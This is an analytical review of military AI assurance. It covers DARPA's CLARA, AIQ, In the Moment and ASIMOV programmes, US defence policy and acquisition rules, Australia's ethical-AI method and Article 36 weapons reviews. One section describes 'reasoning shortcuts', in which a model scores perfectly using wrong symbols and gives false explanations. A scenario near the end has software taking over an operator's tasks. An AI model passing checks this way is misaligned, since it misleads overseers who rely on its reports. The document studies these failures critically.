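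Marra and colleagues, by contrast, call independence a modelling choice and list several systems that represent dependent facts directly. Exact calculation over such models is, in general, at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Some algorithms instead calculate a lower and an upper bound and tighten them until time runs out. For the two bridges, such an algorithm might show that the chance of losing both is between 8 and 11 per cent, which is enough to rule out the reserve route.

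Grosof also proposes "restraint", which lets a reasoner mark some statements as "undefined" instead of working them out. This saves time, but a commander who sees "undefined" next to "civilians present" must not read it as "no".

### What CLARA's teams have to achieve

Grosof's briefing sets these targets for the teams that develop methods:

| Measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and accuracy | Output fully verifiable, error rate no higher than the state of the art | The same |
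| Kinds of technique combined | At least two: one learning, one reasoning | At least three: two learning, one reasoning |
| Computing time | Polynomial when producing answers | Polynomial when producing answers and in training |
| Reliability on the whole task | Better than a conventionally built system | The same |
| Training data needed | Not measured | Less than the state of the art |

DARPA looks at the soundness, completeness and approximation of the proofs. A sound method proves only what follows from the rules, and a complete one finds a proof of everything that follows. The explanations must also be layered, so that a reader can open one step at a time. The briefing gives a limit of ten for their "unfolding expansion", which appears to mean that no step may open into more than ten smaller ones.

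Polynomial time means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the number of steps is the third power of the number of facts, 600 facts take 216 million steps, which a laptop can manage in moments. The tenth power is also polynomial, but 600 facts would then take about 6 × 10²⁷ steps, or some 190 billion years at a billion steps a second. The target rules out the worst kind of growth, but a system that meets it may still be too slow to use.

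Teams choose their own problems and agree the state of the art for each with DARPA's independent evaluators. A team could therefore pick a problem that suits its method. Another bidder worried that teams would instead tailor their methods to the evaluators' "hackathon" test scenarios. DARPA replied that the hackathons account for only part of one of the six metrics, and that the evaluators would not start writing the scenarios until the teams had proposed their own problems. The hackathons offer some protection against an easy choice of problem, since each team has to combine its software with the others' to solve a task it did not pick. One example task runs from recognising a target, through compliance with the rules of engagement, to choosing a weapon.

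These are all targets, and there are no results yet to compare them with. DARPA (2026) moved the deadline for proposals to 17 April, the target date for awards to 16 June and the expected start to 22 June 2026. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards or findings by December 2026. The first phase lasts 15 months, so even if the programme started on time, that phase would not end until about September 2027.

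Others in the US defence department are also funding a five-year, $7.5 million university project, separate from CLARA, to work out the mathematics of combining learning with rule-based reasoning (Ventsias 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*).

### Whether the symbols match the world

CLARA's first target requires output to be fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than the state of the art. The limit on errors is needed because a verified answer can still be wrong. If a network misreads the 7 in 7 + 3 as a 1, software can prove that 1 + 3 = 4, but the answer is wrong. The proof does not check whether a symbol such as "1" or "pedestrian" is tied to the right things in the world, which researchers call symbol grounding.

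*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes "reasoning shortcuts", in which a system gets the right answers from the wrong symbols. These are worse than simple misreadings, which at least show up as wrong answers. In the paper's example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, but its training data record only whether it should have stopped. The network can learn to report "red light" whenever it sees either one and still score perfectly, because both lead to the same decision.

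Suppose the rules change so that in an emergency the car may go through a red light if there are no pedestrians on the road. The car sees a pedestrian, reports a red light and drives on, though every step of its reasoning is valid. Even before the change, its explanation for stopping would have been false, and a formal proof that it always stops for pedestrians would have been about a symbol the car did not apply to real pedestrians.

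This concerns a central aim of DARPA's CLARA programme. Grosof lists "agile updating of knowledge" among the possible benefits, meaning that people could change a rule without retraining the whole system. But changing a rule this way is what turns a harmless shortcut into a dangerous one.

Shortcuts are more likely in some tasks than in others. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes the full digit-addition task as provably free of them. If the network reads each image separately, it can get a sum of 0 only by reading both digits as 0, so it must read zeros correctly. When one digit in a pair is 0, the sum equals the other digit, so these pairs determine how the network must read every other digit.

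The guarantee can fail when some of the pairs are missing. If the only examples containing a 2, 3 or 4 are 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, a network can get both sums right while reading every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3. Adding the example 0 + 2 = 2 rules out this misreading, provided the network already reads zeros correctly. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests this kind of remedy by adding such sums to a restricted task one after another.

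Military data will probably look more like the restricted task, since the rare combinations are often the ones that matter. The most direct remedy is to have people label the symbols, marking which images contain pedestrians and which contain red lights. But labelling is costly and slow, and CLARA's second phase calls for less training data. Marconato and colleagues review methods that need fewer labels and conclude that effective prevention without a significant labelling cost remains an open problem.

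A bidder asked DARPA whether the learned parts would have to supply properly grounded symbols, or whether the team building the shared software library would do that. DARPA replied that the library team's task was easy integration, and that the other teams' techniques "could" address grounding. In that answer, DARPA permits work on grounding but does not require it, and none of the published metrics directly measures whether the symbols are right.

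The reliability target may catch some failures, because it counts correct decisions on unusual cases as well as ordinary ones, but it won't catch a shortcut that leads to correct decisions throughout the test. The evaluators could catch most of these shortcuts with little extra work by scoring the intermediate symbols against labelled images, or by changing a rule halfway through a test and checking whether the decisions remain correct.

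One bidder argued that guarantees about a network's probabilities are possible only if the network is well calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of the images it calls a 1 with probability 0.7 really are 1s. DARPA offered interval bounds in reply. These show uncertainty that a single figure leaves out, but somebody still has to compare them with real images to find out whether they are wide enough.

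### Guarantees about what a model can do

DARPA expects CLARA's teams to build their own logic-based models and will not supply them with language models. Armed forces that adopt a commercial general-purpose model need a way to assess an existing system whose internals they often cannot inspect. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme, announced in 2024, is more relevant to that problem.

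DARPA (2024) complained that evaluators quiz AI systems as they would a person, even though slightly rewording a question can completely change a chatbot's answer. According to DARPA's *AIQ*, the hypothesis under test is that mathematics combined with better measurement can guarantee what a system can do, when that ability will or won't appear, and why.

Ordinary statistics already provides one kind of guarantee. Suppose testers draw n questions at random from a large pool and a model answers a share s of them correctly. With 95 per cent confidence, its success rate on the whole pool is at least

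s − √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 950 correct answers to 1,000 questions, this is 0.95 − 0.039, or about 91 per cent. The testers need four times as many questions to halve the margin.

The guarantee covers only that pool. If the pool contains tidy exam questions about logistics, the 91 per cent doesn't carry over to the same questions as a tired sergeant would type them, let alone to questions about medicine. DARPA wants a theory for determining when a result does carry over. A summary of the solicitation, GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, lists three levels of ambition: specific problems, classes of problems and "natural classes" of problems. For a general-purpose model, deciding what belongs in one class may be much of the difficulty, because users will keep finding new things to ask.

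Another notice, HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, gives the goal as assessing capabilities without access to a model's internals. This is a large practical advantage over formal verification, which needs the network's weights, but it also limits what the result can mean. A commander who knows that a model has a guaranteed 91 per cent success rate on translating intercepted messages still does not know whether that rate is good enough for the decision at hand, or what the model will do when asked for something else.

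Under AIQ, DARPA awarded $3.7 million to Kitware, a software company, to lead testing and build an evaluation toolkit called MAGNET, according to the company's announcement, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). A toolkit can make evaluations more rigorous, but the mathematical guarantee still has to be demonstrated, and DARPA does not appear to have published one for a general-purpose model by December 2026.

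Testing on a random sample of questions also reveals little about how a system would perform against an opponent who deliberately picks the worst one. In a separate DARPA programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), specialists probe military AI systems for weaknesses. According to Granted AI's *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*, a guide from a grant-writing service, bidding closed in June 2025 and the work is secret. No results appear to be public.

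## Human judgement and ethics in American programmes

Some military decisions have no agreed answer to score a system against. If two soldiers are bleeding and a medic can reach only one in time, experienced doctors may disagree about which to treat, and neither a proof nor more test questions will settle it. In March 2022 DARPA announced In the Moment, a programme that measures how a particular person makes such choices and builds an algorithm to choose the same way.

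DARPA planned two years of work on triage in small units and another 18 months on mass-casualty events, with a possible third phase to prepare the technology for use. According to DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM)* (2025), the hypothesis is that people will be more willing to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm aligned with them personally. The programme studies operators in order to build algorithms that can decide without human supervision, or, in its own words as quoted in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities".

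### Turning a medic's judgement into a profile

The researchers describe each person by a few attributes that affect hard choices. One is how strongly a medic tries to save as many lives as possible. A medic who scores high may treat several moderately injured patients before one critical patient, while a low scorer goes to the worst casualty even if fewer people survive. Another attribute is how much weight the medic gives to patients' quality of life afterwards.

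Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe how they measure these attributes. Participants read short triage scenarios, or "probes", each of which forces a choice that reveals one attribute. The team scores the answers, places a small hump at each score and adds the humps together to form a curve. The curve shows both a person's average leaning and how consistent it is. When the team used a single number instead, most alignment scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions that the researchers had written to match perfectly.

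To compare a person with an AI, the team uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the medic's distribution, Q is the AI's and M is the average of the two,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose every probe offers only two options, and a medic picks the one that saves more lives 80 per cent of the time. An AI that also picks that option 80 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0 from her, one that always picks it has a divergence of about 0.11, and one that picks it only 20 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.28.

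The medic and the AI can match perfectly on this measure and still disagree about individual cases. Over ten probes, each might depart from the same usual preference twice, but on different probes. Their distributions would be identical, but they would disagree on four of the ten. The measure captures a general style of decision, and a medic's experience may matter most in her exceptions to it.

Written instructions can be enough to fit an algorithm to a profile. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and "moral desert", and steered existing language models using only such instructions. *ALIGN* (2025) shows the effect in a case with two casualties, a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are more serious, and the unadjusted model treats him first. With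 moral desert set high, the model treats the other casualty first because that person has more "moral merit".

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) presents a related method that makes the setting numerical. A language model predicts how each possible answer scores on each attribute, and the system picks the answer whose scores are closest to a chosen target. If treating the thief scored 0.2 for moral desert and treating the other casualty scored 0.8, a target of 0.9 would put the other casualty first. Lowering the target to 0.3 would put the thief first, with no other change to the system.

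The ease of changing the setting creates a legal problem as well as a moral one. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. An AI that copied a medic's preference for deserving patients could be well aligned with that medic and still break the law. Experts may have good reasons to disagree about triage, but not all of their preferences are fit to copy.

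### Whether medics delegate to an AI that decides as they do

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the most relevant test. The study recruited 75 military medical staff, including 52 combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and the paper gives results for 64 of them. Probes first measured four attributes: how far each person favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, favoured patients from their own unit, protected their own safety, and looked for more casualties instead of staying with the current one.

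The researchers then chose the AI settings closest to and furthest from each participant's profile. Participants saw decisions from an aligned AI, a misaligned one and an unadjusted baseline, and rated their trust in each. They also had to choose which AI they would delegate to.

Trust correlated only weakly with alignment, at 0.22 when the AI matched a single attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation looks larger. Participants picked the aligned AI over the baseline in 85 per cent of the forced choices, but because they had to pick one of the two, this doesn't show that they would rather delegate than decide for themselves.

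Earlier results were weaker. In a trial with 32 military and civilian medical workers, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. They used about 12 probes for each attribute, although their preliminary analysis suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50. In their next study they gave participants clearer information about the severity of injuries, and alignment then predicted trust and delegation for the attribute about saving lives but not for the one about quality of life. The effect for quality of life appeared only after the team changed its scoring method and reanalysed the same data. Such reanalysis gives researchers extra chances to find an effect, so the study of military medics is better evidence, provided its scoring method was settled in advance.

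Cohn's team didn't tell participants whether they were judging a human or a machine. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of alignment, but the study therefore measured trust in a like-minded decision-maker, not trust in software specifically. A medic who knows that the decision-maker is software may hesitate for reasons other than alignment.

Another DARPA-funded study bears on explainability, which counts as half of assurance under CLARA. Smith and colleagues showed triage decisions to 263 civilians without medical training. Some saw explanations, some could open them with a button and some got none. When the AI had made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Ratings were somewhat lower without explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and displaying explanations worked no better than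 letting participants open them. Smith and colleagues suggest that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, but their test for that pattern was not significant either. Results from untrained online volunteers may also be a poor guide to how medics would respond.

The bigger difficulty is that assurance requires justified confidence, and these experiments measure confidence but not whether it is justified. A medic who gives up on badly wounded patients too early would probably trust an AI that does the same. Cohn and colleagues treat the alignment score as a measure of trustworthiness, which claims too much. A more modest use of the score would be to predict which operators are likely to trust a system more than its performance warrants.

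DARPA acknowledged in 2025, two years after the research began, that "we need to understand what to align to". The choice of attributes determines which differences between medics the AI will copy, and data on willingness to delegate cannot show that the choice was right.

### Measuring how hard an ethical situation is

In the Moment fits a system to one person's judgement, while a second DARPA programme, Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), aims to develop a common standard. Its benchmarks would measure the ethical difficulty of a situation and the readiness of an autonomous system to perform in it (DARPA, 2024). *Wanted*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, states that ASIMOV does not build the autonomous systems themselves.

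The call for proposals asked teams to break ethical values into parts, which DARPA calls "systematic decomposition", and to find ways to quantify them. According to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*, teams must also build software that generates many versions of a scenario, from easy to hard. The programme is meant to give the officials who test new equipment a common language for ethical difficulty. A group of specialists in ethics, law and society advises the teams.

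In an invented example, a drone follows a lorry that may be carrying rockets. In the easy version, the road is empty and the rockets are visible. The software could add bystanders, blur the image, shorten the time available or put a child in the cab. Five such factors with four settings each give 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, and ten factors give more than a million. Describing the problem to The New Republic, Peggy Wu, a research scientist at the defence company RTX, said that for her team doubt is "more like probability", and that the calculation quickly "explodes".

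Probability represents some kinds of doubt well. If a blurred drone image could show either rockets or drainpipes, a probability can express that uncertainty. But an officer who knows exactly what is in the lorry and who is sitting beside it may still doubt whether to fire. A better camera would resolve only the first doubt. If both doubts raise the same difficulty score, a developer may reduce the score by improving the sensors and believe that the ethical problem has become easier.

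DARPA awarded seven contracts, one of them to Arizona State University and Australia's University of New South Wales (ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025)). The programme should last 24 months. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the intended framework for measuring ethical readiness to technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how mature an invention is. DARPA's public descriptions give the programme's aims and contractors but no benchmark results, so it's too early to judge whether the method works.

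A score would have several advantages. Testers could run the same scenarios after every software update and notice if a system had become more likely to fire near civilians. They could also compare two suppliers' systems on the same test. Officers would have to state their disagreements about a scenario before a system went into service. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, criticise existing frameworks for offering broad principles without concrete mechanisms and metrics. ASIMOV is an attempt to provide some of these.

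Averaging causes the most serious loss. Suppose a system handles 23 of 25 scenarios perfectly and fails the other two by firing on surrendering soldiers. Its average is 92 per cent, but under the law, good conduct elsewhere doesn't make up for attacking people who have surrendered. Testers can avoid this by making some failures disqualifying, but the benchmark doesn't determine which ones, so someone has to decide. The bidder who asked DARPA about a school bus in a target area faced the same problem.

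A score also does not show why a system made a decision. Two systems might hold fire in the same scenario, one because it has recognised an ambulance and the other because low cloud has confused it. Both earn the same mark unless testers examine why each system acted as it did, which they would also have to do to catch CLARA's reasoning shortcuts.

### What US defence policy requires

The defence department's ethics policy predates both DARPA programmes. In February 2020 the department adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. A 2021 memorandum and a 2022 strategy set out how to put the principles into practice, and the department's AI office followed with a toolkit in 2023 and testing guidance in 2024.

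The main text on weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a human to approve every strike. It covers only weapons, so it does not apply to software that just ranks casualties for treatment.

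In a change of emphasis, the department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for much faster adoption, models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and contracts that permit "any lawful use". The contract demand was central to the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

It is less certain which of the older texts are still binding. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists the 2022 strategy, the toolkit and the testing guidance among the documents that applied to software programmes in November 2025. That list predates the new strategy, so it can't show whether they still apply. A strategy can shift priorities without cancelling earlier policy, and a contract that frees the department from a supplier's restrictions wouldn't by itself free its staff from Directive 3000.09. But where suppliers' restrictions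 disappear, the department depends more on its own rules, so it matters whether those rules reach the people who run programmes.

### How the purchasing rules treat testing and oversight

Lugo and Davis examined this for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's standard route for buying software. They followed two invented programmes through the planning documents the pathway requires. One was a targeting aid that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was a flight planner that uses no machine learning. If the rules left gaps for the targeting aid but not for the flight planner, the gaps probably came from the AI and not from general vagueness in the rules.

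They rated the guidance on five concerns. "Explicit" meant that a document gave a direct instruction, assigned a role or set a trigger for a decision. "Partial" meant that relevant guidance existed but was too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" meant that there was nothing useful. The targeting aid received these ratings:

| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from or how well people labelled it |
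| Testing and evaluation | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data and model |
| Management after fielding | Partial | No set triggers for retraining or fresh approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review point |

The flight planner had no comparable problems. Its operators can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather figures. Operators of the targeting aid have to supervise uncertain recommendations, notice when conditions exceed what the system can handle, and be able to override it. The department's ethical principles and its 2022 strategy address these duties, but the pathway sets no fixed point at which anyone must verify that a programme has provided for them.

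The contrast between "explicit" and "partial" is smaller than it looks, because most of the AI-specific content on both testing and oversight comes from supplementary documents. But every programme must write a test strategy, which gives the testing advice an obvious place to go, although an office that overlooks the advice may still plan tests suited to ordinary software. No required document does the same for oversight. This fits the wider American pattern quite well, since the United States has plenty of policy on human judgement but firmer procedures for testing.

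One person assigned all the study's ratings because only one author had direct experience of defence acquisition, so nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. Both programmes were hypothetical, and the analysis stopped at the end of planning. The study examines the instructions in the documents, not what programme offices do. An office could write an excellent oversight plan without being told to, or follow every rule and still produce a worthless test strategy.

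The ratings also depend on the choice of documents. Lugo and Davis do not list Directive 3000.09 among their principal documents, even though their example system recommends targets for a weapon. If the directive applied to that system, its requirements on human judgement and senior review could raise the rating for oversight. They wouldn't necessarily fill the gap in the pathway, because a programme office would still have to know that the directive applied and work out where in its plans to deal with it.

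Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with compulsory content on data, retraining and human oversight. This would help more with systems that a programme office develops for a particular mission than with general-purpose models, which the department increasingly obtains through licences and shared platforms such as its GenAI.mil service. An officer who starts using one of those models for a new task may not have to write any of the planning documents the study examined.

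## Ethical risk and legal review in Australian defence

Lugo and Davis found that the main American route for buying software requires no document on human oversight. Australian defence scientists had drafted such a document several years earlier. It resulted from a three-day workshop in Canberra that began on 30 July 2019. DSTG ran the workshop with the Royal Australian Air Force and a defence research centre for autonomous systems. The 104 attendees came from 45 organisations, including arms manufacturers, universities and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

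Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, turned the results into a method for project teams. They state on the title page that the document gives participants' views and is not an official Defence position.

Participants sat at eight tables, each with a different military use of AI, such as protecting troops or managing personnel. They posted ethical claims on an online platform, attached evidence for or against them, and voted. Just over half of those attending used the platform, and they posted 84 claims. A claim passed only if more than 80 per cent of voters agreed with it and it had enough evidence and enough contributors. The organisers then consulted defence bodies and sorted the results into 20 topics under five headings, which they call facets:

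| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command, and the education that commanders need |
| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Human factors, transparency to operators, stated confidence, limits of scope, integration, resilience, proven effectiveness |
| Trust | What would justify relying on it? | Safety, testing, misuse, supply chain, dependence on foreign suppliers, support for ethical decisions, people whose data it uses |
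| Law | What keeps its use within the law? | De-escalation, recognising protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record does it leave? | Accountability, explainability |

This filter suits a method that many organisations have to accept, but it favours claims that few people dispute. Evidence against a claim cancelled out evidence for it, so contested claims scored close to zero and the filter removed them. Devitt and colleagues leave those claims for later study.

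The report offers questions instead of principles because participants had noticed that published AI principles could contradict one another. Its topics can also conflict. Under governance, the report cites research in which some information about a machine's reasoning helped operators but too much made them perform worse. Under traceability, participants wanted enough information for an organisation to "rewind" a decision that went badly. A team can probably satisfy both by giving the operator a short explanation and the auditor a long one.

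### Three tools for a project team

The simplest tool is a checklist with six steps. A team describes the military context, the decisions the AI supports, and how the AI works with its operators, including protection against misuse. The team then explains which ethical frameworks it is using, brings in experts, and chooses suitable verification and validation methods.

The context for the program that marks possible mines in sonar images might be clearing a channel, and the decision might be where divers look first. The step about operators would probably be the most useful. Devitt and colleagues warn that people who see a new technology work reliably may never learn its limits. After a few good weeks, a sonar operator might stop looking at images the program leaves unmarked, so the team could include known misses in the training course. The step on verification is less helpful because it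 calls for seeking out best practice in testing without specifying how much testing is enough.

The second tool is the ethical risk matrix, a table with a row for each project activity. The report gives one completed row, shown here with the columns running down the page:

| Column | What the team enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | What it is doing | AI project activity |
| Ethical issue | The issue that the activity addresses | Identify and reduce unjust biases in the algorithm |
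| Risk | Risk to the project's objectives if nobody addresses the issue | High |
| Actions | Specific steps | Evaluate bias and remove it |
| Timeline | When | First and second quarters |
| Outcome | What the steps should achieve | Less risk to the project, for example more support from stakeholders |
| Assignee | Who is responsible | Stakeholder 1 |
| Status | Progress | 50 per cent complete |

The example's vagueness is forgivable in a template. The instruction for the risk column is a bigger problem, because it concerns risk to the project and not to the people the system affects. If the sonar program kept marking fishing nets as mines and divers cut them, the project could still meet all its targets, and a team following the instruction could honestly enter "low" despite the fishermen's losses.

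The contractor would write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan for larger programmes whose ethical risk exceeds a threshold that the report does not specify. The draft instructions place this plan beneath documents that a software contract may already require, such as the software management plan and the verification plan. The plan describes how the AI supports lawful and ethical decisions in the expected setting, names the contractor's legal and ethical experts, and explains how the contractor will supervise subcontractors. It also sets out the contractor's methods for answering the five facet questions. The department would use the plan to follow the contractor's progress and prepare its own legal reviews.

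The draft ties some tests to design milestones, but these check whether the equipment suits the skills and training of the people who will use it. Otherwise, the contractor states its own main objectives and verification methods, which the department can negotiate over but which give it no standard to hold the contractor to. All three tools were still under internal review when the report came out, and comments on the plan were to be sought before it was considered for contracts.

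### A trial on an imagined command system

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes the first formal application of the method. One person on secondment from the prime minister's department did the work in about eight weeks. The subject was a future command system, based on a research prototype that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States had built together.

In a 2018 exercise, the prototype let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so one person could in principle replace 68. The operator chooses a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. One module checks plans against policies such as airspace rules. Another takes the operator through nine steps, based on the laws of armed conflict, before a weapon is released. The study described a hypothetical version fit for deployment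 that would also monitor the operator's voice and eyes, estimate how busy they were, and take over tasks when necessary.

The study used an adapted checklist and left out the matrix and the contractor's plan. It drew on documents, expert interviews and a demonstration of the prototype, then went through all 20 topics and produced seven scenarios of what might go wrong.

In one scenario, a ground robot finds toys and children's books in a building, and the software classifies the occupants as probably children, without a confidence level. Soldiers outside think the occupants are enemy fighters. The commander trusts the software and uses tear gas. The occupants turn out to be fighters, who come out shooting and cause casualties. In another scenario, a cyberattack disables the software while one operator is managing 30 vehicles, a job that would otherwise take about 120 people.

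Gaetjens and colleagues concluded that the department needed policies on accountability, training and data. They asked how much an operator has to know about the origin of a recommendation before it is fair to blame the operator for accepting it. They worried about "moral crumple zones", in which a person takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled. They also advised developers that a less efficient algorithm that reasons more as people do may sometimes help the decision-maker more than the fastest or most accurate one.

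These findings describe possible failures but not how likely they are. Gaetjens and colleagues acknowledged that they had not had time to examine existing policies thoroughly, so those policies may already fill some of the gaps they reported.

The people who trialled the method found it comprehensive and flexible, but too large for a small team to apply evenly. They suggested first rating each topic from 1 to 3 for the system being assessed, then spending most of the time on topics rated 3. They also wanted a glossary, worked examples for each tool, and a clearer link between the tools and the facets. Two of the gaps they noticed are surprising in a method about ethics and law. The law facet covers little beyond protected symbols, surrender and de-escalation, and the accountability topic is mainly about keeping records, not about who answers for a bad outcome. Kate Devitt was the lead author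 of the method and a co-author of the trial, so the favourable verdict would carry more weight if an outside team confirmed it.

### What a weapons review decides

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions separately requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

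The legal review covers the weapon's normal, expected use. Reviewers cannot determine whether a particular future attack would cause excessive civilian harm, because that depends on who is near the target at the time. They can, however, attach conditions, for example by approving a munition for use on the open sea but not in harbours.

"Means or method" is broader than "weapon", which makes software hard to classify. There is a strong case for reviewing the module with nine steps before weapon release, and almost none for reviewing a program that orders spare parts. A program that recommends targets to a human falls somewhere in between. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) says staff must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" on whether AI in a weapon system needs a review, and at what stage or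 stages.

### The evidence a reviewer needs about a learned component

Suppose the weapon is a munition with a learned component that picks out armoured vehicles. To judge whether its users can direct it at military targets, a reviewer needs to know which objects it misidentifies as armoured vehicles and in what conditions. The reviewer also needs to know where the training images came from, what the munition does when its classification is uncertain, how long a person has to stop it, and whether troops will receive the version that was tested.

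The rarest errors may matter most, and they need the most testing. Suppose the munition encounters 300 ambulances in trials and never selects one as a target. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.01, so the trials show only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an error. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use, so 300 frames of one ambulance on a sunny road would be much weaker evidence.

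Devitt and colleagues expect weapons reviews to be difficult for systems that find their own solutions, because nobody can test a learned component on every case. They also note that an adversary can target the classifier with misleading images.

Some workshop participants wanted weapons that recognise a red cross or red crescent and abort the strike, since people have attacked hospitals by mistake. Engineers can test this behaviour. A reviewer would want to see trials with faded, dusty and half-hidden symbols, and with false ones, because an enemy might paint a red cross on a rocket launcher. That would be unlawful, but it would still protect the launcher from the weapon, and a force that lost soldiers to such a launcher might be tempted to switch the feature off.

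Some of the evidence may belong to other parties. Gaetjens and colleagues found that even close allies had not shared full information about the components they contributed to the command system, which made exhaustive testing extremely difficult. Software updates can also make earlier results unreliable. The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate for recognising an ambulance, so even a reviewer with perfect data would have no legal threshold to compare them with.

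### Checks from design to use

Australia's answer is to spread the checks over the life of a weapon, so that no single review has to carry all the weight. In 2019 it described this "system of control" to the UN group of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva, in a working paper listed in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. The system has nine stages:

1. Legal and policy framework
2. Design and development
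3. Testing, evaluation and review
4. Acceptance, training and certification
5. Selection of weapons before deployment
6. Limits on how the weapon may be used
7. Certification and training before deployment
8. Strategic and military controls on the use of force
9. Evaluation after the action

If trials show that the munition misidentifies tractors as armoured vehicles at dusk, the designers can retrain it. If retraining doesn't work, a commander can choose another weapon for farming country, or restrict this one to daylight, a short period and a marked area. If it still hits a tractor, the case should go back to the designers after the evaluation.

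Each later stage depends on what people learned earlier. The officer who sets the limits needs to know about the tractors, but will not if nobody tested the munition over farmland at dusk. The remaining stages will then have the same gap. The nine checks therefore provide less protection than they appear to, unless some of them collect new evidence.

Lawyers have also asked what standard the checks apply. An assessment of the Australian system in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) argues that policy on military AI generally lacks a middle layer between principles and practice, a legal standard against which performance figures could be measured. A list of stages shows where someone could apply such a standard but does not supply one.

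Australia has a practical argument for expecting its forces to be careful. The Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, a statement to other governments, calls a ban on lethal autonomous weapons premature and says that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". Few commanders would want a weapon that might attack their own troops. But unpredictability is a matter of degree, and a force losing a war might accept a lot of it, especially if the errors mostly harmed other people.

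### Whether the paperwork tests anything

A team could complete the checklist, the matrix and the contractor's plan without finding out how its system behaves. In the sample row, "50 per cent complete" refers to the work done, not the remaining bias. The trial covered 20 topics but measured nothing, although what it examined did not yet fully exist. Testing the seven scenarios was outside the trial's scope.

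Devitt and colleagues call for repeated testing and prototyping, which the tools are not meant to replace. They also argue that developers who already have to document technical risks should document ethical ones in the same way. This would at least make it harder for a team to claim later that nobody had thought of a problem.

A stronger reply is that thinking through a system on paper can reveal faults that component tests miss. In another of the seven scenarios, the software correctly detects that a tired operator is overloaded and starts assigning vehicles itself, but a rule stops it from reassigning any the operator has already tasked. The operator had put several good vehicles on minor jobs, so the software sends less and less suitable ones to urgent jobs, and some of those missions fail. A rested operator in the same exercise keeps control and does much better. The workload monitor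 and the assignment rule both work as designed, so each would pass a test against its own requirements.

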